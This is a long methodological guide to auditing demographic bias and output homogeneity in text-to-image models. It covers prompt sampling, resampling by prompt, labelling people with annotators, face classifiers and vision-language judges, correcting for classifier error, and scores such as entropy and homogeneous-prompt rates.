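A tester who can generate 1,000 images could use the prompt "a person" for all of them, or make 10 images for each of 100 prompts. The first option gives a precise estimate for that prompt but almost no information about others. The second gives a much better estimate of how the model behaves in general, but 10 images are too few to judge any single prompt. If a model draws men 80% of the time for a prompt, 11% of its batches of 10 will be all male.

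The number of prompts varies widely between audits. Balestri concentrated on four wordings, while *A Large Scale Analysis* made 200 images per model for each of 3,217 prompts, 40 for each opening.

The general question is harder to answer because the images for one prompt tend to be alike. Miller separates two sources of variation in tests of language models, and the reasoning carries over directly to images. One is the difference between prompts. The other is chance within a prompt, which shrinks as the tester makes more images. With *m* prompts chosen at random and *K* images for each, the variance of the average share is

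(variance between prompts + average variance within prompts / *K*) / *m*

Suppose the male share averages 50% over all prompts but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The variance between prompts is then 0.3² = 0.09, and the average variance within prompts is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, for four ways of dividing 1,000 images among prompts.

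| Prompts | Images per prompt | Standard error of the average male share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

A tester who treated the 1,000 images as independent would report an error of 1.6 points regardless of the number of prompts. With ten prompts, the actual error is six times as large.

The same correction can convert the number of images into an effective sample size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard formula for the design effect, 1 + (*K* − 1) × ρ, where *K* is the number of results in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. In this example ρ is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. With 10 images per prompt the design effect is 4.24, so 1,000 images give about as much precision as 236 independent ones.

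Generating one image per prompt gives the best estimate of the overall share, but it cannot detect prompt-level collapse. A sensible compromise is to generate at least 300 images for each of a few prompts that ask only for a person, then 10 or 20 for each of 100 or more other prompts. You can then generate 100 new images for any prompt that looks collapsed.

### Resampling by prompt

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results already collected. For an audit with many prompts, it should draw whole prompts:

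1. From the list of *m* prompts, draw *m* at random, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the images for each prompt drawn, counting them twice if the prompt came up twice.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* resamples in this way. Different wordings of the same request should be resampled together, since they are not independent either. Resampling individual images would repeat the mistake of treating them all as independent.

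When only the overall rate has been kept, a cautious option is to count each prompt as one observation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, had 670 outputs from 52 prompts but had kept only the overall rate for some of them, so it calculated a Wilson interval as if there had been 52 observations.

Resampling works poorly with few prompts. Four wordings of "a person" cannot represent prompts in general, so the tester should report each one separately. Resampling also fails when every image shows a man, because every resample will be all male too. The tester can then apply the rule of three to the prompts. If none of 100 randomly chosen prompts produced a woman, probably less than 3% of the prompts they were drawn from would produce one with the same number of images per prompt. Even a good interval applies only to prompts like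 those on the list, and a list of jobs is not a random sample of what people ask for.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that 57.6% of its 4,000 images for historically female jobs showed men, with a *p*-value of about 3 × 10⁻²². The *p*-value calculation treats the images as independent, although they came from ten jobs and 20 seeds. The percentage is accurate for those images, but the *p*-value greatly overstates the evidence about historically female jobs in general.

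### Common design errors

*A Friendly Face* made 12 images per adjective. A group that appears in 5% of a model's images for a prompt would be missing from about 54% of batches that size. A tester can pool small batches to study an average, but can't use one to show that a particular prompt never produces a group.

**Cues hidden in the prompt.** A prompt can point to a group without naming it. Mucher and colleagues used surnames as stand-ins for race, and for "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim" all three models came close to the racial mix in US census data. A prompt with a surname therefore doesn't leave race open. Activities and places can have a similar effect. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) searched for wordings that shift gender. For prompts that put a person in some context, the male share was 80% with wordings steered towards men and 31%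 with wordings steered towards women.

Cues are easy to miss when writing realistic scenes. In a check on 300 items from *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a language model judged 98% of the plain "a photo of" prompts to be free of cues, but only 37% of the original scenes. Asking someone to guess the group from the text alone is an easy way to find cues the writer missed.

**Curated images.** When DALL·E 2 returned a drawing or a black-and-white picture, *A Friendly Face* ran the prompt again until it got a colour photograph. This happened only a few times, but rerunning prompts changes the sample if the rejected pictures tend to show different people from the ones kept. Picking the best of four images is worse, because the tester's taste then affects the result.

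Choosing prompts by their results can exaggerate the stereotyping in the images used to choose them. *IMPLICIT-Bench* kept prompts whose images leaned towards a stereotype. In a sample of about 300 of these prompts, 87% leaned that way on the original seeds but only 61% did on new ones. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared its four open models with GPT-image-1 on the five jobs where the open models had been most stereotyped. The open models drew 84.5% men and GPT-image-1 drew 68.5%, but the choice of jobs favoured GPT-image-1.

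**Uncounted refusals.** Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, and for 44% of those about race. GPT Image 2 failed on 0.3%. The two models' scores are therefore based on different sets of prompts. *IMPLICIT-Bench* advises testers to report refusals for each type of prompt and not to fill in the missing images with guesses.

A tester can still work out how much the refusals could have changed the result. If 21.2% of requests fail and 90% of the returned images show men, the male share across all requests would have been 71% had every missing image shown a woman, and 92% had every one shown a man.

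*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators could not assign a gender in 12.48% of 6,000 images, because the images showed no person, no clear face or more than one person. Automatic classifiers may label such images anyway, so the tester has to filter them out first.

The filter can introduce bias. Wei and colleagues replaced every image in which their software found no face. They rejected the most images for "fearful", because several models often drew people covering their faces with their hands. They published the rejection rates, so readers can see where images were lost. *A Large Scale Analysis* kept 2.29 million of its 3.22 million images. It dropped any image that showed both a man and a woman, and any prompt with fewer than 100 usable images out of 200. Those rules suit a study of which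 gender a model links with an activity, but in a test for collapse on group prompts they would remove the images that show variety.

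## Labelling the people in the images

Once the images are ready, the tester has to turn them into counts. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* found that most bias studies do this by labelling each depicted person by attributes such as gender or skin tone. The labels can come from people, a face classifier or a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Testers can also measure skin colour directly or compare images without naming any group.

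| Method | What the tester does | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Shows each image to several people, who choose from a list | High, and rises with every image | People disagree, especially about skin tone |
| Face classifier | Runs software that finds the face and returns a label | Almost nothing per image | Errors can favour one group |
| Vision-language model | Asks the model a fixed question about each image | A fee or computing time per image | Unreliable on unclear categories |
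| Skin-tone measurement | Finds the skin in the image and averages its colour | Almost nothing per image | Lighting changes the result |
| Clusters of similar images | Compares the images with a reference set | Low, once the reference set exists | No percentages for named groups |

### Human annotators

Annotators look at each image and choose a label for each attribute, ideally with the option to decline. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) had three people judge each video, offered them "Other" and "Can't answer", and used the majority's choice. *A Friendly Face* instead averaged its three annotators' labels, which preserved disagreement in the score. If two people marked a figure's skin as darker (+1) and one as in-between (0), the figure scored 0.67.

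Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *A Friendly Face* reported these values for images made in October 2022:

| | Gender | Skin colour | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Midjourney | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Agreement was lowest for Stable Diffusion, whose images were the least realistic, so these numbers are mostly of historical interest. Skin colour was hard to judge partly because the lighting varied, which is still a problem.

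Race is easier to label for some groups than for others. Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to identify the race of faces. The participants were right 89% to 97% of the time for White, Black and Asian faces, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another.

People remain the best standard for perceived attributes, since the question is how a figure looks to a viewer, but labelling by hand takes a lot of work. Three people labelling three attributes in the 1,224 images of *A Friendly Face* had to make about 11,000 judgements. At the same rate, the 56,000 faces in the study by Wei and colleagues would have required about 500,000.

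Testers should keep the images that annotators disagree about. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) replaced every image that its annotators were unsure of or disagreed about, until all the labels were unanimous. Every remaining figure was clearly male or clearly female, so the results could not show how often the models drew anyone else.

### Face classifiers

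A face classifier first finds the face and crops the image around it. A neural network trained on labelled photographs then gives each category a score, and the highest score becomes the label. FairFace, a network that predicts gender, race and age, and DeepFace, a software package containing several networks, are common choices. CLIP can also classify faces by matching each one to captions such as "a photo of a woman".

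Researchers test a classifier on generated faces by naming the group in the prompt and checking whether the classifier returns it. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) did this with prompts such as "a group of three Black women", which gave 1,832 usable faces. FairFace and CLIP classified gender correctly for over 99% of faces and race for 95% to 96%, compared with 93% and 88% for DeepFace. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) also found FairFace more accurate than DeepFace, at 100% versus 96% on gender and 93% versus 88% on race.

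These tests may be too easy. When prompted for "a Black woman", a model may draw a more typical example than the Black women it draws for "a person", and faces from prompts that don't specify a group can be harder to label. The tests also rely on the model having drawn what the prompt specified.

A high average can also hide errors that all go in one direction. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested three classifiers on faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. The table shows how often each classifier returned the prompted gender when the prompt gave only race and gender.

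| | Women, version 2.1 | Men, version 2.1 | Women, version 3.5 | Men, version 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 96.8% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| InsightFace | 80.9% | 87.5% | 83.0% | 89.8% |
| DeepFace | 51.1% | 99.6% | 76.5% | 100% |

DeepFace labelled almost half of the women from version 2.1 as men. It did worse on Black women, recognising 32.5% of them from version 2.1 and 58.5% from version 3.5. Doh and colleagues cropped out clothing and background, which may have made their test harder than the two earlier ones.

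The errors also depended on the prompt. For "unhappy" women from version 3.5, DeepFace was right only 9.7% of the time. If a model drew equal numbers of unhappy men and women, DeepFace would label about 95% of them as men, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had collapsed. FairFace was much more accurate. When Wei and colleagues checked it on each of their six emotions, it correctly labelled at least 97% of each gender, so their finding that emotions change who appears is unlikely to come from gender labelling errors.

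In the validation by Wei and colleagues, FairFace's overall accuracy on real photographs was 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age, though most of its age errors were between neighbouring age groups. It was much less reliable on Indian and Latino faces than on other faces, so Wei and colleagues merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one category, "Others". Merging made the counts more stable, but a model that drew only Indian people would get the same score as one that drew only Latino people.

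FairFace is the better default for a large audit because it costs almost nothing to run and anyone can repeat the measurement with the same version.

### Vision-language models as judges

To label images with a vision-language model, the tester sends it each image with a fixed question and a list of permitted answers. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other. On a random sample of 300 images, the kappa between two human raters was 0.79, and the average kappa between Gemini and each rater was 0.72. Agreement on the Hispanic category, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.46. Gemini tended to answer "Hispanic" for people the human raters saw as White, which could make an all-White batch look mixed.

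Gender is easier to label. The AI judge in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) agreed with a human rater about whether the person was a man in 135 of 140 images. Most disagreements involved ambiguous images, such as those with an obscured face, where the human was more willing to guess.

These judges agree less with people on more subjective questions. *IMPLICIT-Bench* compared people's ratings with those of two vision-language models. The correlation was 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age together, but on other kinds of bias it was only 0.51 for one model and 0.60 for the other. Even on race, a model could fail to detect bias that people saw. People gave one image of a golf-cart driver an average rating of 4.25, while Qwen3-VL gave it 0.

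The wording of the question also affects the labels. When Luccioni and colleagues had one model caption their images, 98% of the captions contained a gendered word. When they asked another model which word best described the person's appearance, only 46% of its answers contained one. A fixed list of answers, which should include "cannot tell", prevents this variation.

The main advantage of these judges is flexibility. They can use hair and clothing as well as the face, and a tester can add a category without training a new classifier. The record should include the version of a hosted judge as well as that of the image model.

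### Skin tone

Older studies often used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types and was designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues explain in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) that the scale began with four types and that the two darkest were added later. Critics say it still favours lighter skin. The Monk scale, named after the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones and describes how skin looks. Google released it in 2022, according to *Skin Deep* (2023).

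The Monk scale's ten tones give more detail, but annotators often disagree on the exact one. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), annotators chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time but were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Testers can therefore use the scale to compare broad ranges of skin tone, but a one-step difference is weak evidence.

Annotators' backgrounds can also affect which skin tones they choose. Schumann and colleagues showed images to professional photographers, and on a few images, photographers in India tended to choose Monk tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States tended to choose 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend using annotators from varied backgrounds and collecting more labels per image. In *FACET* (2023), a collection of labelled photographs, each annotator could choose several tones for one person.

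Software can measure skin colour without a scale. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, did it as follows:

1. A neural network marked which parts of the image were skin, and the researchers excluded images that were less than 10% skin.
2. Software converted the colours of those pixels to CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences.
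3. It calculated the lightness, L*, and a hue angle showing how red or yellow the skin was.

An older measure, the individual typology angle, uses only lightness and the blue–yellow axis. Matias and colleagues note that ignoring the red–green axis leads to systematic errors.

All these measurements describe the colour in the picture, which can differ a lot from the skin tone a viewer would infer. Matias and colleagues say that someone with the darkest Monk tone can look like a 3 on the scale under intense light. Balestri, whose audit also measured skin colour from pixels, notes that warm light, soft shadows and makeup shift the result. Adding "daylight" and "neutral background" to the prompt, as Wilson and colleagues did, reduces the problem, but the extra words could change who appears.

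*TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) measured the error on 7,299 images in varied lighting, about three quarters of them AI-generated. Annotators had sorted the people into six skin tones, discounting the effect of the lighting. The typology angle gave the right tone for 25% of the images, compared with 17% for random guessing. Five vision-language models scored between 40% and 49%, with a bias towards lighter skin. A classifier trained on the same collection reached 74%.

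Skin tone also cannot stand in for race. Monk stresses in *Skin Tone and Medical Devices* that the two are different characteristics and that skin tone varies widely within each US census category. Mucher and colleagues found that people labelled Black had an average lightness of 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's images and 50.1 in Imagen 4 Fast's, on a scale from 0 to 100. A lightness cut-off that found the Black people in Stable Diffusion's images would miss many of those in Imagen's. A model that drew only East Asian people could also produce much the same range of tones as one that drew only White people. Tone is still worth measuring alongside race, because race labels would not reveal a model that drew Black people only with light skin.

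### Comparing images without naming groups

Luccioni and colleagues wanted to study gender and ethnicity without assigning either to an invented person. Their method, in *Stable Bias*, had four steps:

1. They combined four options for gender with 17 for ethnicity in the prompt "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". One option for each was to leave it unspecified. This gave 68 prompts and, with three models, 2,040 reference images.
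2. They converted each image into an embedding, using a vision-language model that they had asked about the person's appearance.
3. A clustering program sorted the 2,040 embeddings into 24 regions of similar images.
4. They generated images for 146 professions and counted how many fell into each region.

The researchers describe each region by the most common words in its reference prompts and don't assign an identity to any image. A region can therefore be linked with both "woman" and "non-binary", or with several ethnicities.

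One region contained 40.1% of the profession images. Most of its reference images came from prompts that said "man" or gave no gender, and "White", "Caucasian" and no stated ethnicity were all common. When a prompt left these details out, the models therefore tended to produce people who resembled their images of White men. This is evidence of a default, and it doesn't depend on a classifier to label the people in the images.

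The method also showed which models' images varied with the profession. Luccioni and colleagues sorted the professions into five bands by the share of US workers who were Black, from 4.7% in the lowest band to 22.1% in the highest. Across these bands, the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in regions linked with the word "Black" rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. For DALL·E 2, it stayed between 3.4% and 5.3%, which looks more like a general default than a stereotype about particular jobs.

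The method still depends on categories, because someone has to choose the identity words for the reference prompts, and these came mostly from the US census. The reference images also come from the models under test, so if none of the models could draw a group, no region would represent it. Because a region is not a group, the method cannot produce a figure such as "96% White". It works best as a check on whether a result depends on one classifier's labels.

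### How label errors change the verdict

Suppose a classifier labels 4% of a model's people as non-White. Two error rates determine what that means. Sensitivity is the share of non-White people whom the classifier labels non-White, and specificity is the share of White people whom it labels White. The observed share combines correct labels with false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

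Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests, and the same algebra applies to images.

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 labels 4% of people non-White, the true share is 0.01/0.77, or about 1.3%. In a batch of 1,000 people, about 13 would be non-White. The classifier would correctly label about ten of them but also mislabel about 30 White people, so three quarters of its "non-White" labels would be wrong. With a sensitivity of 0.50 and perfect specificity, the same 4% would mean a true share of 8%, about six times as high. The observed figure alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

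False alarms are especially damaging to strict tests. If every person in 100 images is White and the classifier's specificity is 0.97, the chance that it labels all 100 as White is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rule that counts a prompt as homogeneous only when every label matches would miss about 95% of such prompts.

Missed minorities have the opposite effect, and they could matter for *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which used DeepFace and reported 76.4% men. One of the researchers checked 50 of its 8,100 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The paper acknowledges that this check was small and had a single reviewer, but argues that only an implausibly large error in one direction could explain the result.

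Doh and colleagues found large errors in that direction. DeepFace recognised only 51.1% of women in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. If the same rate applied here, the true share of women would be about 46%, and most of the skew would disappear. But at that rate, about 11 of the 50 checked images should have had wrong labels, and only two did. At the 76.5% rate for version 3.5, the true share of women would be about 31%, and three or four wrong labels would be expected, which is consistent with the check. The images probably do lean towards men, but the lean may be smaller than reported.

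Even accurate classifiers can distort small differences. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, collected human labels for thousands of generated faces and compared them with classifiers' labels. A gender classifier with about 97% accuracy misestimated a gender's share of the images by 5% of its true value. Correcting for the classifier's error rates reduced the error to 0.6%. Some previously published improvements in fairness were smaller than the uncorrected error.

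With more than two groups, a confusion matrix replaces the two error rates. Each row shows how the classifier labels people from one group. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) explains that the expected observed shares equal the transposed matrix times the true shares, so the tester can invert the matrix to recover the true shares.

### Checking a sample by hand

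The correction's accuracy depends on the error rates used, which should come from hand-labelled images made by the model under test. Suppose annotators check 100 White faces and find that the classifier got three wrong. The specificity is 97%, but its Wilson interval runs from about 91.5% to 99%. With an observed share of 4% and a sensitivity of 0.80, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 3.8%. The model has collapsed in either case, but we cannot tell from this sample whether it ever draws a non-White person.

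It is better to check every image with a rare label and a random sample of the rest, because a purely random sample will contain very few of the rare labels. For example, a classifier might label 64 of 1,600 images non-White. Annotators check all 64 and agree with 17. They also check 300 of the other 1,536 and find one non-White person, which suggests about five among the 1,536. The estimated total is therefore 22 non-White people, or 1.4%.

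The tester needs to weight this sample before calculating sensitivity. Annotators labelled 18 people as non-White, and the classifier had found 17 of them. The one it missed represents about five people, so sensitivity is about 17 out of 22, or 77%, compared with 94% without weighting.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that combines the uncertainty from the main batch and the hand-labelled one. They suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten examples of each true label, then adding labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. When a group is rare, this usually requires checking many people from the majority, because a small change in specificity has a large effect on the estimate.

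Error rates measured for a labeller on one model's images should not be reused for another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case with language models where using the same error rates for both models made the worse one look better. This risk grows as sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator in the correction, approaches zero.

The results from Doh and colleagues show the same risk for images. If Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 both generated 50% women, DeepFace would count about 26% for 2.1 and 38% for 3.5. The newer model would look fairer only because DeepFace recognised more of the women in its images.

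### The dispute over perceived categories

Luccioni and colleagues object to labelling in principle, arguing that gender and ethnicity are fluid and that appearance cannot determine either. Many studies use a binary gender and a fixed list of ethnicities for convenience, and these choices can cause harm when they carry over into later systems. The categories also depend on the country. Mucher and colleagues, who used "Hispanic" because it matters in US data, acknowledge that Hispanic people can have any appearance. Wilson and colleagues chose to measure skin tone partly to avoid treating race as biological or visually stable.

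Defenders of labelling reply that an audit describes a collection of images, and that viewers will see gender and race in it whether or not a researcher records them. Wei and colleagues call their four racial categories a "measurement device" and do not claim they are natural or universal. Mucher and colleagues argue that the US Constitution restricts classifying people by race to distribute benefits or burdens, but that courts have treated classification used to investigate discrimination differently.

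The defence is convincing for audits that report group shares and publish their error rates. Testers cannot show that a group is missing without a way to recognise it, and even the cluster method needs identity words. But the objection should change how testers work. They can allow answers outside the binary, as *FACET* did, and report how often annotators could not decide. *A Friendly Face* also kept its annotations private so nobody could use them to categorise real people.

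Broad categories are better at finding a collapse than at ruling one out. If 96% of the people in a batch fall into one broad group, dividing the other groups more finely will not change that. But a balanced result can hide a missing subgroup. When Doh and colleagues asked both versions of Stable Diffusion for Asian people, every face looked Northeast Asian. A classifier with a single "Asian" category would have labelled them all correctly without showing that South and Southeast Asian people were absent.

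## Scoring a batch of images

After labeling the people in the images, the tester counts how many fall into each group. The table below shows invented counts for five racial groups across five prompts, with 20 images per prompt.

| Prompt | White | Black | East Asian | Indian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person" | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "a farmer" | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "a doctor" | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
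| "a teacher" | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "a musician" | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All 100 images | 88 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

A score reduces such a table to one number. Let *p*(*g*) be group *g*'s share of all 100 images, and let *K* be the number of groups the tester looked for, here five. The entropy H of the shares is 0.716 bits. The last score also needs a reference distribution, the mix of groups the tester compares the output with, which here is 20% for each group.

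| Score | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-group share | The highest *p*(*g*) | 88% |
| Normalised entropy | H / log₂ *K* | 0.31 |
| Effective number of groups | 2 to the power H | 1.64 |
| Number of groups present | Groups with at least one image | 4 |
| Homogeneous-prompt rate | Prompts with only one group / all prompts | 40% |
| Distance from the reference | Half the sum of the gaps between each group's share and its reference share | 0.68 |

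Four of the five groups appear in these images, but 88% of the people are White. A tester who reports only one of these scores can make the model look good or bad, depending on which one they choose.

### What each score misses

**Largest-group share** is the easiest score to understand, but it doesn't measure how the people outside the largest group are divided. The other 12 people could all be Black or could come from four groups, with the same result. The pooled share also depends on the list of prompts. Ten of the 12 people who were not White came from the prompt "A musician", and without it the share would be 97.5%.

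**Normalised entropy** runs from 0, when everyone is in one group, to 1, when all groups are equally common. It depends on the tester's list of categories. Adding two categories that never appear would lower the score for the same images from 0.31 to 0.26. The tester also has to state whether they pooled all the images or averaged the entropies of the individual prompts. Averaging gives 0.20 here.

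**The effective number of groups** is the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy as the batch. It equals 2 raised to the entropy in bits, or *e* raised to the entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ecologists use it to count species. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out that such numbers can be compared by ratio, so a batch that scores 4 is twice as diverse as one that scores 2. Empty categories do not affect the score. But different batches can get the same score, and it doesn't identify the dominant group. For example, a batch of 80 White people and 20 Black people scores 1.65, as does a batch of 20 White people and 80 Black people.

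Other versions of the effective number give more weight to common groups. One divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives 1.28 here, and the most extreme divides 1 by the largest share, which gives 1.14. Testers also rescale the number in different ways. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the variety in generated images of countries, subtracts 1 from the effective number and divides by *K* − 1. This gives 0.16 for the invented batch, about half the normalised entropy, although both scales run from 0 to 1.

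**The number of groups present** gives three Latino people the same weight as 88 White people. It also rises with batch size. A group with share *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of appearing in a batch of *n* images, and the sum of these chances is the expected number of groups. With the pooled shares in the table, that is 2.7 groups for a batch of 20 and 3.9 for a batch of 100.

Even a balanced model can miss a group in a small batch. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model that generates five groups with equal probability would include all five in 86% of 16-image batches. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, all five appeared for only 9% of their prompts, so batch size explains little of the shortfall.

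**Distance from a reference distribution**, which statisticians call the total variation distance, is the fraction of images that would have to show someone from a different group for the batch to match the reference. At 0.68, 68 of the 100 images would have to change to make the group shares equal. The distance can change a lot with the choice of reference. Against an invented population that is 60% White, 12% Black, 5% East Asian, 3% Indian and 20% Latino, it is only 0.28. Choosing the right reference is partly an ethical question.

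The distance also doesn't show which groups a model draws too often or too rarely. Mucher and colleagues compared their three models with US census data and found average distances of 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Stable Diffusion had the largest distance but drew too few White people, while the other two drew too many, so a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean collapse onto White people.

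Chance also inflates the distance in small batches. A model that drew five groups with equal probability would have an average distance of about 0.17 in batches of 20 and 0.08 in batches of 100. Entropy tends to come out too low in these batches because rare groups are often missing.

Onoda and colleagues use a rescaled distance called the Fairness Score, which is 1 when groups have equal shares and 0 when everyone is in one group. The invented batch scores 0.15. On race, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.29, 0.42 or 0.49, depending on which of three automatic labellers they used. A difference of up to 0.20 between two audits could therefore come entirely from the labelling.

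### One exception in twenty

The homogeneous-prompt rate depends on the mix of people generated for each prompt, so it can reveal changes that pooled shares hide. *Imagen 3* reports that the share of people perceived as masculine fell only from 67% in Imagen 2 to 63% in Imagen 3, but the share of prompts whose images showed a single perceived gender fell from 50% to 15%.

The rate has a weakness: one exception is enough to change a prompt's result. "A doctor", with 19 White people and one East Asian person, counts as heterogeneous, just as "a musician" does with only ten White people. The invented batch therefore has a heterogeneous rate of 60%, even though four of its five prompts are at least 95% White.

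If a model draws one group with probability *p* for a prompt, the chance that *n* images include at least one exception is

1 − *p*ⁿ

If a prompt produces one group in 95% of images (*p* = 0.95), a batch of 20 images counts as heterogeneous 64% of the time, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. This calculation leaves out the tiny chance that all 20 images show the same other group.

| Largest group's true share | 4 images | 20 images | 100 images |
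|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 19% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 4% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |

The rate therefore depends on the batch size as well as the model. At a true share of 95%, increasing the batch from 4 images to 100 raises the pass rate from 19% to 99.4%. Heterogeneous rates from tests with different numbers of images per prompt cannot be compared.

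If the tests have published their counts, a tester can put them on the same footing by working out what a smaller batch would have shown. Suppose one test has 100 images for a prompt, 95 of them in one group. The chance that 20 images drawn at random from those 100 all miss the five exceptions is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.32

The prompt would therefore have passed a 20-image test about 68% of the time. Averaging this figure over all prompts gives a pass rate that can be compared with one from a 20-image test, provided the prompts and categories also match.

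Entropy distinguishes a prompt with one exception from a mixed one. Among the invented prompts, "a doctor" and "a musician" both pass, but their normalised entropies are 0.12 and 0.77. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports both pass rate and entropy. For race in DALL·E 3's images of individuals, 52% of prompts were heterogeneous over 20 images, but the entropy was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester would expect a 52% pass rate if every prompt produced one group about 96% of the time.

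A tester can also replace the one-exception rule with a cut-off, for example by reporting the share of prompts where the largest group makes up at least 95% of the images. A single stray image in 100 then no longer changes the result. The batch still needs to be reasonably large, because with 20 images a group's share can change only in steps of five percentage points.

### Collapse on combinations of attributes

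A batch can be balanced on every single attribute and still contain only two kinds of people. Suppose half of 100 people are women and half are young:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 0 |
| Men | 0 | 50 |

Gender and age each have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two groups. But there are no old women and no young men. The joint entropy treats each combination as a group of its own:

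H(gender, age) = −Σ *p*(gender, age) log₂ *p*(gender, age)

Here the joint entropy is 1 bit, so the effective number of combinations is two. If age were unrelated to gender, the joint entropy would be the sum of the separate entropies, 2 bits, and the effective number would be four. The 1-bit difference is the mutual information between gender and age. In a milder case, with 40 young women, 10 old women, 10 young men and 40 old men, the joint entropy is 1.72 bits and the effective number is 3.3.

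A low joint score can also come from one skewed attribute, so a tester has to compare the joint entropy with the sum of the separate entropies to tell whether the attributes are linked. Onoda and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was close to even on gender, but its Fairness Score for ten combinations of race and gender was 0.42 to 0.53. Race alone was already skewed, so the low joint score does not show that race and gender were linked.

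Scoring race, gender and age jointly takes many more images than scoring each separately. Five races, two genders and three age bands make 30 combinations, and a batch of 20 images would miss about half of them on average even if the model were equally likely to draw each one. With just ten equally likely combinations, Onoda and colleagues calculate that only 7% of 16-image batches would include them all.

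Small batches can also make unrelated attributes look linked. To check, the tester can randomly shuffle the age labels among the images and recalculate the joint entropy, about a thousand times. Shuffling removes any real link but keeps the number of images and the share of each age group. If the original joint entropy is well below nearly all the shuffled values, the link is unlikely to be due to chance. If there are too few images to examine all the attributes together, the tester can examine the attributes in pairs.

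### Scores without group labels

A tester can also measure how alike the images are without sorting them into demographic groups. The simplest score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of images, but a few repeated people can produce the same average as many people who look somewhat alike.

Take two invented batches of four faces. In the first batch, faces 1 and 2 are identical, faces 3 and 4 are identical, and the two pairs have nothing in common:

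| | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Face 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Face 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Face 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first batch of four images has two distinct faces, each appearing twice. Of its six pairs, two have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0, so the average is 0.33. The second batch has four distinct faces, but every pair has a similarity of 0.33, so its average is the same.

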